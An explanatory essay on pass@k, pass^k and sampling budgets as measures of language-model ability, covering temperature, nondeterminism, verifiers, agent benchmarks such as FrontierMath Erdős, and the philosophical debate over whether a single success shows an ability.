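# Pass@k and sampling budgets as definitions of what a language model can do

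## How a language model is sampled and its successes counted

Pass@k is the probability that a language model solves a task at least once in k attempts. Researchers first used it to score computer programs that models had written. Since about 2024, some have also used it to define what a model can do at all. The difficulty with this use is that the answer seems to depend on the sampling budget, which is the number of attempts allowed and the limit on tokens, turns, time or money for each. Suppose a model receives the same problem a thousand times and answers correctly once. Someone who asks it once will almost certainly get a wrong answer and conclude that it can't solve the problem, while someone who can make a thousand attempts and has some way of spotting the correct answer will get the solution.

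### Why one prompt gives many answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software around the model picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the output ends. The probability of a whole output is therefore a product: the probability of its first token, times that of its second given the first, and so on. Small doubts compound. If a solution runs to 200 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.99, that exact text comes out only about 13% of the time. (Other texts may be correct too, and the chance of a correct answer is the sum over all of them.)

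A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution from which the software picks each token. Temperatures below 1 favour the likely tokens, and at 0 the software always takes the most likely one. Always choosing the most probable text works badly for open-ended writing. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that searching for high-probability text sent GPT-2 into repetitive loops, while sampling from the full distribution produced gibberish. They attributed the gibberish to tens of thousands of improbable tokens whose small probabilities add up. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 0.95, sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest.

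At temperature 0 the same prompt should give the same output every time, but in practice it often doesn't. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines report giving a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different texts. The texts first diverged after 102 tokens, when 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The differences arose because the server processes requests in batches whose size varies with the load. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding and occasionally changes which of two closely matched tokens scores higher. When the engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 outputs were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of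 Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces similar differences to the number and version of the graphics processors. The effect is largest in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, so an early rounding difference can change much of the text that follows.

An attempt, or sample, is one complete output drawn independently from the model on the same task. When the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps, the whole run is one attempt. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested a model on repairing real faults in software from GitHub, which it did by working back and forth with a set of editing tools. Each run counted as one attempt and had no access to the others.

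### The chance of at least one success

Call p the per-attempt success rate: the probability that one attempt at a given task succeeds under stated settings. An attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all k of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, or (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^k

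For p = 0.001, this gives a 0.1% chance of at least one success in one attempt, about 63% in 1,000 and over 99.9% in 10,000. A run of 1,000 attempts contains one success on average, but about 37% of such runs contain none and about 26% contain two or more. A 50% chance of at least one success takes 693 attempts, and a 95% chance takes 2,995.

Real tasks have success rates all over this range. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gave single-attempt success probabilities on three programming exercises for a 12-billion-parameter version of Codex, a model OpenAI had adapted to write code. The probability was 0.9 for adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for undoing a simple scrambling of a string. For the two harder exercises and the one-in-a-thousand case, the formula gives the following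 chances of at least one success.

| Per-attempt success rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 17% | 84.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |

The formula applies to one task at a time, so an average success rate over many tasks cannot be used as p. Codex solved 28.8% of its test problems with one attempt each. If every problem had had that success rate, ten attempts at each would have solved almost 97% of them. The actual figure was 46.8%, because many of the problems were far harder than average.

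The calculation also assumes that p, the probability that a single sample succeeds, is known. Estimating p from a finite number of samples is a separate statistical problem, and a single success leaves it quite uncertain. For example, a model with p = 0.0002 still produces at least one success in about 18% of runs of a thousand samples.

The value of p depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. Chen and colleagues found that one mid-sized Codex model did best at a temperature of 0.2 with one attempt per problem and at 0.8 with 100 attempts. They attributed this to the greater variety of outputs at high temperature. The formula helps explain the shift. On a single task, a higher p raises pass@k for every k, so the best temperature for that task does not depend on the number of attempts. The best temperature for the average over many tasks can depend on it, because with 100 attempts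 the easy problems pass at either setting and the score depends on the hard ones. If sampling were perfectly deterministic, p would be 0 or 1, and a thousand attempts would give the same result as one. If every correct solution needs some token that nucleus sampling has cut off, p is exactly 0 and no number of attempts will succeed, even though the model gave that token a positive probability.

### Verifiers, and training against them

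A verifier decides which attempts succeeded. For code, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and check the results against the expected ones. For formal mathematics it is a proof checker, and for school mathematics an answer key. A reward model (a second model trained to score outputs) or a person can also serve as the verifier. Verifiers sometimes accept wrong outputs and reject right ones, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the rates of these two errors as separate quantities. Either error distorts p, which is strictly the rate at which outputs pass the check. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, for example, one model could not reach 100% on a set of grade-school word problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each, because one answer in the answer key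 was wrong.

The base model is the model before the further training under discussion. It has often had only pretraining, the initial stage in which it learns to predict text, but it may have had more. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with pretrained models for mathematics. For code and for problems with images, they started with models that had already learned to follow instructions.

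In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, an automatic check gives a fixed reward to the model's correct outputs and nothing to the rest, and the training algorithm makes rewarded outputs more probable. The name was introduced in *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on refining open language models after pretraining. The method aims directly at raising p, but it can do so only where some sampled outputs are correct. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a problem on which every sampled output is wrong gives the training no success to reinforce. At p = 0.001, sixteen attempts at a problem will include at least one success about 1.6% of the time.

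### Where pass@k came from

Chen and colleagues credit pass@k to *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019), a paper on translating pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in ordinary language, into working C++. *SPoC* called the measure "success rate at B" and defined it as the share of test problems for which the system found an acceptable program within B trials. Each trial was one compilation and one run against the tests. Using only the most likely translation of each line solved 25.6% of the problems according to the abstract (24.6% according to the introduction), and a budget of 100 trials raised this to 44.7%.

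This differed from pass@k in the present sense because the system drew nothing at random. It ranked 100 candidate translations for each line and tried combinations from the most probable downwards, so its trials were not independent and the formula above does not describe them. In 44.8% of the programs from problems absent from its training data, at least one line had no correct translation among the 100 candidates. Kulal and colleagues calculated that even an unlimited budget would therefore solve at most 55.2%. Repeated sampling from a language model is not limited to a fixed list of this kind. A follow-up on the same data, *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (2020), kept the budget of B attempts per problem and treated it as a measure of search efficiency.

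The Codex paper replaced ranked search with random sampling and made pass@k a standard measure. Its test set, HumanEval, consists of 164 hand-written programming problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. Most earlier work on code generation compared a model's program with a reference solution, which penalises correct programs that are written differently. Chen and colleagues argued for running the code because programmers judge code by whether it passes its tests. They argued for allowing many attempts because programming involves drafts and bug fixes, which repeated sampling roughly imitates. Codex solved 70.2% of HumanEval with 100 attempts per problem, compared with 28.8% with one.

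The Codex paper did not define ability by sampling results. Its appendix lists sufficient conditions for calling a model "capable" of a task, and none depends on the number of samples. A model qualifies if one can get it to do the task by better prompting or by fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, or if it does something else that requires doing the task. But the team was already starting to treat sampling results as limits. When it assembled extra training problems, it had Codex try each one 100 times and discarded any problem without a success as either ambiguous or too difficult.

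Pass@k went from scoring code to describing the model when researchers applied it to mathematics. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning and found that training improved the accuracy of a majority vote over K answers but left Pass@K unchanged. The paper attributed this to training making correct answers already within the model's range more likely to win, without adding to its "fundamental capabilities". Yue and colleagues then extended pass@k to every kind of task with a checkable answer, and said they were using it to find the boundary of what a model can reason out, not to measure practical usefulness. They count a problem as within the model's "potential scope" if any one of k outputs is correct. In the cases they stress, k reaches 128 or 1,024, so one correct answer in a thousand can be enough. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize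 Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026) still treated success at large k as the edge of a model's reasoning capacity.

### Three questions about the same thousand attempts

Once the task, the settings and the verifier are fixed, the model's success rate can be measured, and people can agree on it even if they disagree about everything else here.

Whether the model has the ability is a harder question, because no value of p settles it by itself. If any chance above zero were enough, a model that gives every sequence some probability would count as able to solve every problem, since, as Brown and colleagues observe, it would do so with unlimited samples. Yue and colleagues grant that even tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary would eventually produce a correct solution. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random drawing would produce a particular 20-token answer about once in 10^94 attempts.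 Nobody wants to call that an ability, so the claim needs either a minimum rate or some condition on how the success came about. Philosophers dispute whether doing something once proves that one can do it. A low p does not prove inability either. Codex wrote buggier code when its prompt contained subtly faulty examples than when the examples were clean, and Chen and colleagues concluded that it was capable of better code than it had produced.

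Whether someone could get a correct result from the model depends as much on that person's budget and means of checking answers as on the model. Repeated attempts may cost little. In the software-repair experiments of Brown and colleagues, an attempt with the cheapest model cost about 0.7 US cents at 2024 prices, so a thousand would have cost about seven dollars. Those tasks had unit tests that could identify a working repair. Without such tests, a person whose model succeeds once in a thousand attempts may be unable to tell the right answer from the 999 wrong ones. A further-trained version of Codex produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of the HumanEval problems within 100 attempts, but when Chen and colleagues chose a single program per problem by the average log-probability the model gave its tokens, only 44.5% of the choices were correct.

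## Pass@1, pass@k and success on every attempt

Researchers can summarise the same attempts in several ways, and the choice can determine which of two models scores higher. Pass@1 is the average per-attempt success rate over a set of tasks, which is useful to someone who will ask once and use whatever comes back. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. It matters to someone who can check every output and loses little by discarding the failures.

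A shop that lets a model handle refunds can't discard the failed attempts, because each one reaches a customer. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k") for uses like this. It is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, again averaged over the tasks. In their tests, a second language model plays the customer of a shop or an airline. The model being tested talks to this customer, follows written company rules and changes a database. A run succeeds only if the database ends in the one correct state and the tested model has given the customer the required information. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

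A majority vote draws k answers and submits the most frequent one. It needs no verifier, but the answers must be comparable, as numbers are. It succeeds when the correct answer is the one the model gives most often, which is why reinforcement learning could improve DeepSeekMath's majority vote without improving its pass@k.

In 2022, DeepMind evaluated AlphaCode, its system for programming contests, by the share of problems it solved with n submissions chosen from k samples. AlphaCode generated a great many programs per problem, discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement, and submitted at most ten of the rest. The score depends on how well the system chooses. It would equal pass@n if the system picked its n submissions at random, and pass@k if it always submitted a correct program when the samples included one.

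### Two models that swap places

Two hypothetical models attempt the same ten problems. Model A has a 0.3 chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Model B solves five of the problems every time and never solves the other five.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 30% | 50% |
| pass@2 | 51% | 50% |
| pass@10 | 97% | 50% |
| pass^2 | 9% | 50% |
| pass^10 | 0.0006% | 50% |
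| majority vote of 10, if A's wrong answers are all different | about 85% | 50% |
| majority vote of 10, if A always gives the same wrong answer | about 5% | 50% |

Model B is ahead with one attempt and model A with two or more, as long as someone can recognise a correct answer. If every attempt has to succeed, B wins easily. Either model can win under majority vote, because the result also depends on how A's wrong answers are spread, which p doesn't capture. Two correct answers out of ten are enough for A to win the vote if its wrong answers are all different, but it needs six if it keeps making the same mistake.

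Real agents fall between these two extremes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve configurations of coding agents ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks, or 60,000 runs in total. One agent, built on DeepSWE-preview, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had been equally hard for it, as for model A, the same pass@1 would have given a pass@5 of about 88% and a pass^5 of about 0.5%. If it had behaved like model B, all three figures would have been 34.4%. So this agent nearly always solves some tasks, almost never solves others, and has a sizeable group in between where the outcome varies from run to run.

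### Why temperature belongs to the measure

The success rate p depends on the sampling settings, so pass@10 at temperature 0.2 and at temperature 1.0 are different measurements. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) defines a "temperature profile" for each question, which is the success rate as a function of temperature.

A higher temperature makes sampling more random, which tends to lower pass@1 but raise pass@k when k is large. Suppose a low temperature gives success rates of 0.9 on an easy problem and 0.005 on a hard one, and a higher temperature gives 0.8 and 0.02. Raising the temperature lowers the average pass@1 from about 45% to 41%. With 100 attempts, the easy problem is almost certain to be solved at either temperature, while the chance of solving the hard one rises from 39% to 87%, so the average pass@100 rises from about 70% to 93%. Chen and colleagues found in 2021 that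 the best temperature for Codex rose with the number of attempts. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (2026) reports that later studies found the same pattern in other models and tasks, but that it isn't guaranteed in general. It proves that the pattern holds when a higher temperature does proportionally more good, or less harm, on hard tasks than on easy ones.

Recent measurements support this tendency, with exceptions. *CarBoN* (2025) found that lower temperatures worked better with few samples and higher temperatures with many. In the code-writing experiments of *S* (2025), however, results improved up to a temperature of 0.7 and then levelled off or fell. A higher temperature sometimes helps even on the first attempt. In one of the set-ups that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks per run at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at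 temperature 0. For Devstral-2, another coding model, they found no significant difference between temperature 0.2 (63.5%) and temperature 0 (63.8%).

Sampling at a single temperature may also miss problems that the model would solve at another. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. The average success rate over 1,024 attempts per problem was nearly the same at every temperature, but the best temperature differed from problem to problem. Sampling at several temperatures solved 13.3 percentage points more of the problems than sampling only at the default of 0.6. This can happen if, for example, a model solves one problem with p = 0.1 at a low temperature and never at a high one, and solves another with p = 0.1 at the high temperature and never at the low one. Averaged over the two problems,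 pass@1 is 5% and pass@100 is 50% at either temperature, but splitting the hundred attempts evenly between the temperatures gives a 99.5% chance of solving each problem.

So a low pass@k may be partly due to the sampling settings. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* that their reinforcement-trained models produced less varied outputs, and that a higher temperature or a looser nucleus cut-off recovered some of the pass@k at large k. They advise treating pass@k as an informative but not exhaustive measure of the limits of a model's reasoning.

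### What a budget does to a headline

The sampling budget also limits the length of each attempt. Epoch AI, which tests and tracks AI models, gives an example in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). GPT-5 scored 25% on a set of hard mathematics problems under Epoch's usual token limit and 29% under a limit ten times higher. It had exceeded the usual limit on only 3% of the problems, so some of the gain was probably chance variation between the two runs.

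A much larger case is FrontierMath Erdős, introduced in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026). It consists of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt per conjecture, which ends after $300 of computing or 72 hours. Of the five models tested, only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any. It solved two, one for $218 and the other for $247.

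The published score is therefore 3%, but *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom's paper on the benchmark, describes a third solution from the same run. Astra disproved a conjecture from 1931, probably the oldest of Erdős's problems that was still open, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded the solution from the score because it had cost $405, more than the $300 limit. OpenAI had not yet announced prices for the model, so the software calculated spending at an older model's prices. The real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that appeared to reach the limit had in fact cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom concede that the correction is imperfect, since the agent paced its work by a display that overstated its remaining budget.

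Epoch also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once. The total cost was over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Other people were also working on the problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks results, lists 17 as solved by 29 October.

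| What counts | Solved | Share of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, one attempt, at most $300 at real prices | 2 | 3% |
| Astra, the same run with the limit as the software applied it | 3 | 4% |
| Astra, any attempt by Epoch | 5 | 7% |
| Anyone, with or without AI, by 29 October 2026 | 17 | 25% |

The count of five solved conjectures is not a pass@k score, because the attempts differed in budget and set-up, and some conjectures got more attempts than others. The repeated attempts do show that p varies widely between conjectures. Astra succeeded in six out of six attempts on one of the two benchmark conjectures it solved and in four out of four on the other. It disproved the 1931 conjecture in two out of four attempts and proved two others in one out of three attempts each. It made 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures, and all of them failed.

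Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that spending more produces more solutions. The limit on each attempt seems to have mattered a good deal here. All four successful runs on the three extra conjectures cost more than $300 (from $363 to $1,384), so a $300 limit would have cut them all short, however many such attempts Epoch had made. The return on spending also fell steeply. Including failures, the cost per solution was about $10,000 in the benchmark run and at least $44,000 over all attempts.

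### What published scores give and leave out

Most published scores for agents are pass@1 from one run per task. Bjarnason and colleagues describe this as standard in research papers, model releases and leaderboards, and say that reports too rarely state the number of runs. In their experiments, the best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Papers often report improvements of two or three points.

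Two runs can get the same score by solving different problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 research-level problems, one through the web app and one through Epoch's own software. Each run solved six problems (13%), but only four (8%) were solved both times. Together the runs solved eight, which is a pass@2 of 17%.

Cheng and colleagues report "avg@32" for a 2024 mathematics competition and "avg@4" for several other tests. These scores estimate pass@1 by averaging over 32 and 4 attempts per problem. Readers can easily confuse them with pass@32 and pass@4, which would generally be much higher.

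Newer agent benchmarks tend to report more about repeated attempts. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gives an average score, pass@3 and pass^3. It grades runs on a scale and counts 0.75 or more as a pass. The ranking of models by pass^3 hardly changes for thresholds between 0.70 and 0.80 but changes more at 0.90. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests analytical work in several stages, makes three attempts per task and finds that consistency varies with the kind of task as well as the agent. On one kind, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equals its pass@3, so it passes either all three attempts at a task or none. On another, 11 of 13 agents have a pass^3 of zero. One failed attempt per task is enough to produce that score, but the paper reports that the failures recur.

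Announcements of single achievements often give the least information about how the result was obtained. Adamczewski and Bloom discuss a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in a 2026 lecture on AI solutions to open problems that companies announce successes but not failures, and often disclose neither the number of attempts nor the computing cost. Without knowing how many attempts failed, readers can't calculate a success rate.

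### The case against pass@k for agents

Several papers in 2026 argue that pass@k is the wrong measure for agents that act without supervision. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks a flight correctly 70% of the time, which has a pass@3 of about 97% and a pass^3 of about 34%. The paper calls pass^k the true measure of readiness for production. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) calls pass@k "dangerously misleading" for such agents and attributes the same two percentages to empirical testing. These percentages are exactly what the formulas give for a single task with p = 0.7. The gap would be smaller over a varied set of tasks with an average success rate of 70%.

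Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, add that an engineer runs a coding agent once and needs it to work. They also describe the mistake of putting the number of unit tests into the pass@k formula in place of the number of attempts. A single program that passes 4 of its 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, even though it has failed. Their main evidence comes from simulated agents, so it shows how large the error can be but not how common it is. Their proposed replacement, "reliability@k", fixes the counting but still gives the probability of at least one success in k attempts, not the chance that a single run works. An agent with a 30% chance of success on a single run would score 83% at k = 5.

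The objection is sound where nobody checks the result or where a failed attempt does damage. Pass@k assumes that each attempt starts afresh, but a customer-service agent that has refunded the wrong order can't simply try again. The objection is much weaker for a proof in Lean, where the checker rejects failed attempts and one success is enough. Yao and colleagues made the same distinction when they introduced pass^k. They kept pass@k for discovering solutions and proposed pass^k for work that has to be consistent.

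Pass^k is limited because it describes repeated attempts at the same task, while a shop's agent mostly handles different requests. If eight requests were drawn at random from the retail tasks, GPT-4o's chance of handling all of them would be 0.61^8, or about 2%, compared with its pass^8 of 25%. For a stream of different requests, the relevant figure is pass@1, measured over enough runs to be reliable.

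Some critics still accept pass@k as a measure of what a model can do. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* says so directly, and *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* allows it as a theoretical gauge of a base model's peak. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) more cautiously says that the gap between pass@1 and pass@k reveals solutions the model can produce but doesn't produce consistently, and that pass@k neither predicts nor bounds what the model could do after further training.

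## Whether a single success shows an ability

Suppose a model fails at a problem 612 times and outputs a correct solution on attempt 613. A short argument concludes that it has the ability:

1. The model solved the problem on attempt 613.
2. Whoever does a thing can do it.
3. So the model can solve the problem.

Philosophers call the second premise Success and have argued about it since at least the 1970s, mostly with examples from darts. The examples are about people, but they apply to sampling with little change. In one, a child hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws, odds that also fit the sampling case.

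The first premise holds only if the verifier was right to accept the output. It also treats the model as something that acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) reserves the word "ability" for agents and classes an object's powers, such as a glass's disposition to break when struck, separately. Ordinary English is less strict. Santorio points out in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals* that people say steel is able to withstand a pressure of 100 tons. In *Chance, Ability, and Control*, Mandelkern (2024) imagines a lift that has a 70% chance of holding if someone loads it with 3,000 pounds. The chance that the lift is able to carry that weight seems to be 70%, and he takes the claim that it is able to do so to be about what happens if you try loading it. Somebody prompts a language model just as somebody loads the lift, so the argument doesn't depend on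 whether a model can try to do anything.

The conclusion that the model "can solve the problem" could refer to a specific ability or a general one. A specific ability is an ability to do something at a particular time and place, and a general ability is an ability to do that kind of thing. A good golfer who misses an easy putt has the general ability to sink such putts, but arguably lacked the specific ability to sink that one. A wild thrower who hits the bullseye at 3 pm may have been able to hit it then without being able to hit bullseyes in general. Mandelkern expects everyone to agree that Success is false for general abilities, because doing something once doesn't show that you can do it in general. So the argument fails if the conclusion means that the model has a general ability to solve the problem. Philosophers disagree about the narrower claim that the model was able to solve it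 on attempt 613.

### Darts, spelling and control

The best-known objections to Success come from Kenny (1976), in *Human abilities and dynamic modalities*. In one of his examples, a man who is terrible at darts gets a single bullseye in his whole life, and he can't repeat it because he lacks the ability. Kenny also says that he himself can't spell "seize". He guesses the order of the vowels and gets it right half the time. Mandelkern notes that the two examples make different points. The darts player's inability to repeat his throw shows that he lacks a general ability, which nobody disputes. The spelling example challenges Success for specific abilities, because Kenny denies that he can spell the word even when he spells it correctly.

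*I Believe I Can*, by Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, introduced the example of Susie, a small child who is bad at darts but says she is able to hit the bullseye "on this throw". She might hit it, but few people would agree beforehand that she is able to. A natural explanation is that being able to do something requires control over it. Boylan (2019), in *Abilities and Success*, describes the same intuition with a surfer. Someone who says in advance "I can surf that wave" is making the strong claim that surfing it is within their control, and a lucky ride wouldn't prove them right.

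Boylan builds a counterexample to Success from this intuition. A dart player always hits the board, but he often hits the bottom half when he aims for the top, and vice versa. He knows that his next dart will land in one half or the other. If Success were true, he could either hit the top on this throw or hit the bottom on this throw, and Boylan thinks the player can't claim even that much. Suppose the board is instead divided into a million tiny numbered regions. The dart will land in one of them, so Success implies that there is a particular region that he can hit, which would be an incredible boast from such a player.

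Sampling from a language model always produces some text, even when that exact text was very unlikely. If an output has 200 tokens and each had a probability of 0.8, the chance of that exact text was about 4 in 10^20. A success in such a case implies that the model was able to produce, on that attempt, a text that it would almost certainly never produce again from the same prompt.

Santorio offers another test. If Success is valid, then "If Maria hits the target by sheer luck on this throw, she is able to hit it on this throw" should be a truth of logic, but it doesn't sound like one. In an earlier draft of his paper, Mandelkern (2023) granted that the sentence is odd, but replied that many logical truths are odd to say and that he was inclined to count this as one of them.

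### After the putt drops

One argument for Success comes from how people talk about past actions. Boylan observes that once someone has sunk a putt or ridden a wave, one has to concede that they were able to do it. He calls this inference, from having done something to having been able to do it, Past Success. Denials of ability provide further evidence. "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I will" sounds incoherent, and it still does with "might" in place of "will". Boylan calls the inference behind this Can't-entails-won't. It looks like the contrapositive of Success, since if being unable to do something implies not doing it, then doing it should imply being able to.

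Mandelkern also argues from probability. In the example, Susie hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. The obvious estimate of the chance that she will be able to hit it at 3 pm is 0.1%. If ability required control, the chance would have to be zero, because everyone is certain that she has no real control over where the dart goes.

Perhaps people who answer 0.1% are only giving the chance that Susie will hit the bullseye. To separate this from the chance that she is able to hit it, Mandelkern supposes that there is a 50% chance that she won't throw. The chance of a bullseye at 3 pm is then 0.05%, but the chance that she is able to hit one still seems to be 0.1%. In all his examples, the chance that someone can do a thing is at least as high as the chance that they try and succeed. Success would explain this pattern, because a statement is always at least as probable as anything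 that implies it.

On this view, Kenny was wrong about "seize". There is a 50% chance that he can spell it on a given occasion, which is too low for him to claim that he can, but the claim may still be true. Mandelkern gives the same answer to another of Kenny's examples, in which someone draws a card blind from a shuffled pack. Kenny held that she can't draw a red card on request, and can't draw a black one either. Mandelkern replies that if she is trying for both, then on any given draw either she can draw a red card or she can draw a black one, but nobody knows which.

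These judgements are Mandelkern's own, backed by informal polling, and people often reason badly about probability. He argues that this case differs from the known fallacies, where people can usually see their mistake once someone explains it. Here, he knows of no explanation that would move people from 0.1% to zero.

### Boylan's account: what is settled and what is open

Boylan accepts Past Success and Can't-entails-won't but rejects Success. He can do this because he allows some claims about ability to be neither true nor false.

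Boylan starts with claims about the future. Suppose a ruler will toss a fair coin tonight to decide whether to fight a sea battle tomorrow. On a long-standing view, "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" is neither true nor false today, because nothing has settled the matter. But if the battle takes place, people looking back may say the prediction was right. Boylan represents an open future as a set of possible histories that are identical up to now and then diverge. A claim is true if it holds in all of them, false if it holds in none, and indeterminate otherwise.

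To evaluate "She can do it", list the actions available to her and consider what would happen if she took each one. The claim is:

- true if at least one action would settle that she does it;
- false if every action would settle that she doesn't;
- indeterminate otherwise.

Suppose a single attempt has a success rate of 0.001 and the choice of tokens is truly random. The options are to run the attempt or not. Not running it settles that no solution appears. Running it doesn't settle whether one appears, because only some of the histories in which it runs contain a correct solution. So before attempt 613, "The model can solve the problem on this attempt" is indeterminate, even if the attempt is in fact going to succeed. In that case Success fails, because neither option settles that a solution will appear.

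After the model solves the problem on attempt 613, every history that is still possible includes the correct solution. It is then settled that running the attempt led to a solution, so the model was able to solve the problem on that attempt, as Past Success requires. Can't-entails-won't also holds. "The model can't solve it on this attempt" is true only if both options settle that no solution appears, and one of the two has to happen, so no solution will appear. Success, the principle that the model can solve the problem if it will, doesn't follow from can't-entails-won't, because contraposition is only safe when every claim is either true or false.

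Attempt 612 had the same chance of success as the attempt that succeeded. But because it is now settled that attempt 612 failed, the account awkwardly implies that the model was not able to solve the problem on that attempt. The account also doesn't distinguish high chances from low ones. As long as failure is still possible, the claim that a model can solve a problem on the next attempt is as indeterminate with p = 0.9 as with p = 0.001.

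The evidence for Past Success may also be weaker than it looks. In *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis*, Boylan and Schultheis note that "Luc was able to lift the suitcase last night" has a reading that implies he did lift it. French has separate forms for the two readings: "Luc a pu soulever la valise" implies that he lifted it, while "Luc pouvait soulever la valise" doesn't. Boylan and Schultheis argue that the first form presupposes that Luc tried. On their theory, being able to lift it means that he would lift it if he tried, so if he tried and was able to, he lifted it.

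If people hear "was able to" as meaning roughly "did", then saying that a golfer wasn't able to sink the putt she has just sunk amounts to denying that she sank it, which would sound wrong whether or not ability requires control. Santorio raises a similar doubt about Boylan's past-tense examples. On this reading, "The model was able to solve the problem on attempt 613" adds very little to saying that the model solved it on that attempt.

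### The rival accounts

Mandelkern and Boylan start from a theory they published with Schultheis in 2017. On this theory, someone can do something if some action is available to them such that, if they tried it, they would do that thing. Mandelkern combines this theory with a different treatment of "if". On his treatment, if someone tries and succeeds, then "If she tries, she will succeed" was true, even though nothing had settled that she would. The probability of that sentence beforehand was the chance that she would succeed if she tried. So before each attempt, the claim that the model can solve the problem on that attempt has probability p.

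Pass@k gets less support from ordinary speech. Mandelkern describes Ann, who has two packs of cards and can draw one card without looking. Asked for the chance that she can draw a club, people may say a quarter, or that it is certain, since the packs contain clubs and nothing stops her from reaching for one. The 2017 theory also permits a third answer, the chance that at least one of the packs would give her a club. This is 1 − (3/4)^2, or 7/16, which is the pass@2 of a task with p = 1/4. Mandelkern doubts that the sentence can have this meaning and concedes that this may be a serious problem for the theory. Ann would have a 7/16 chance of getting a club if she could draw from both packs, as pass@k assumes. When she has only one draw, what she "can" do, in the ordinary sense, seems to depend on her chance on that draw.

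Santorio preserves something like the control intuition without mentioning agency. On his account, saying that someone is able to do something presupposes that, if they do it, some state of theirs is causally sufficient for it in the circumstances. An expert's intention to throw is sufficient for hitting the target if nobody pushes her and there is no gust of wind, but a beginner's isn't, because chance also affects the throw. When the presupposition fails, the claim is neither true nor false. This would explain why it sounds odd to say that someone with a ticket in a fair lottery is able to win, and also odd to say that she is unable to.

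Mandelkern objects that questions about probability make no sense when their presuppositions are false. For example, if Liam has never missed a rent payment, we can't sensibly ask how likely he is to miss another one. But we can sensibly ask how likely Susie is to be able to hit the bullseye.

The disagreement would disappear if "able" had two meanings. The philosopher Alfred Mele draws a distinction of this kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the simple sense, people are able to do whatever they do, so someone who rolls a six was able to roll a six. In the intentional sense, ability requires some degree of control. Mandelkern doubts that the intentional sense exists. If it did, the sentence "There is no chance that Susie will be able to hit the bullseye, but she might hit it" should have a sensible reading, and he can't find one.

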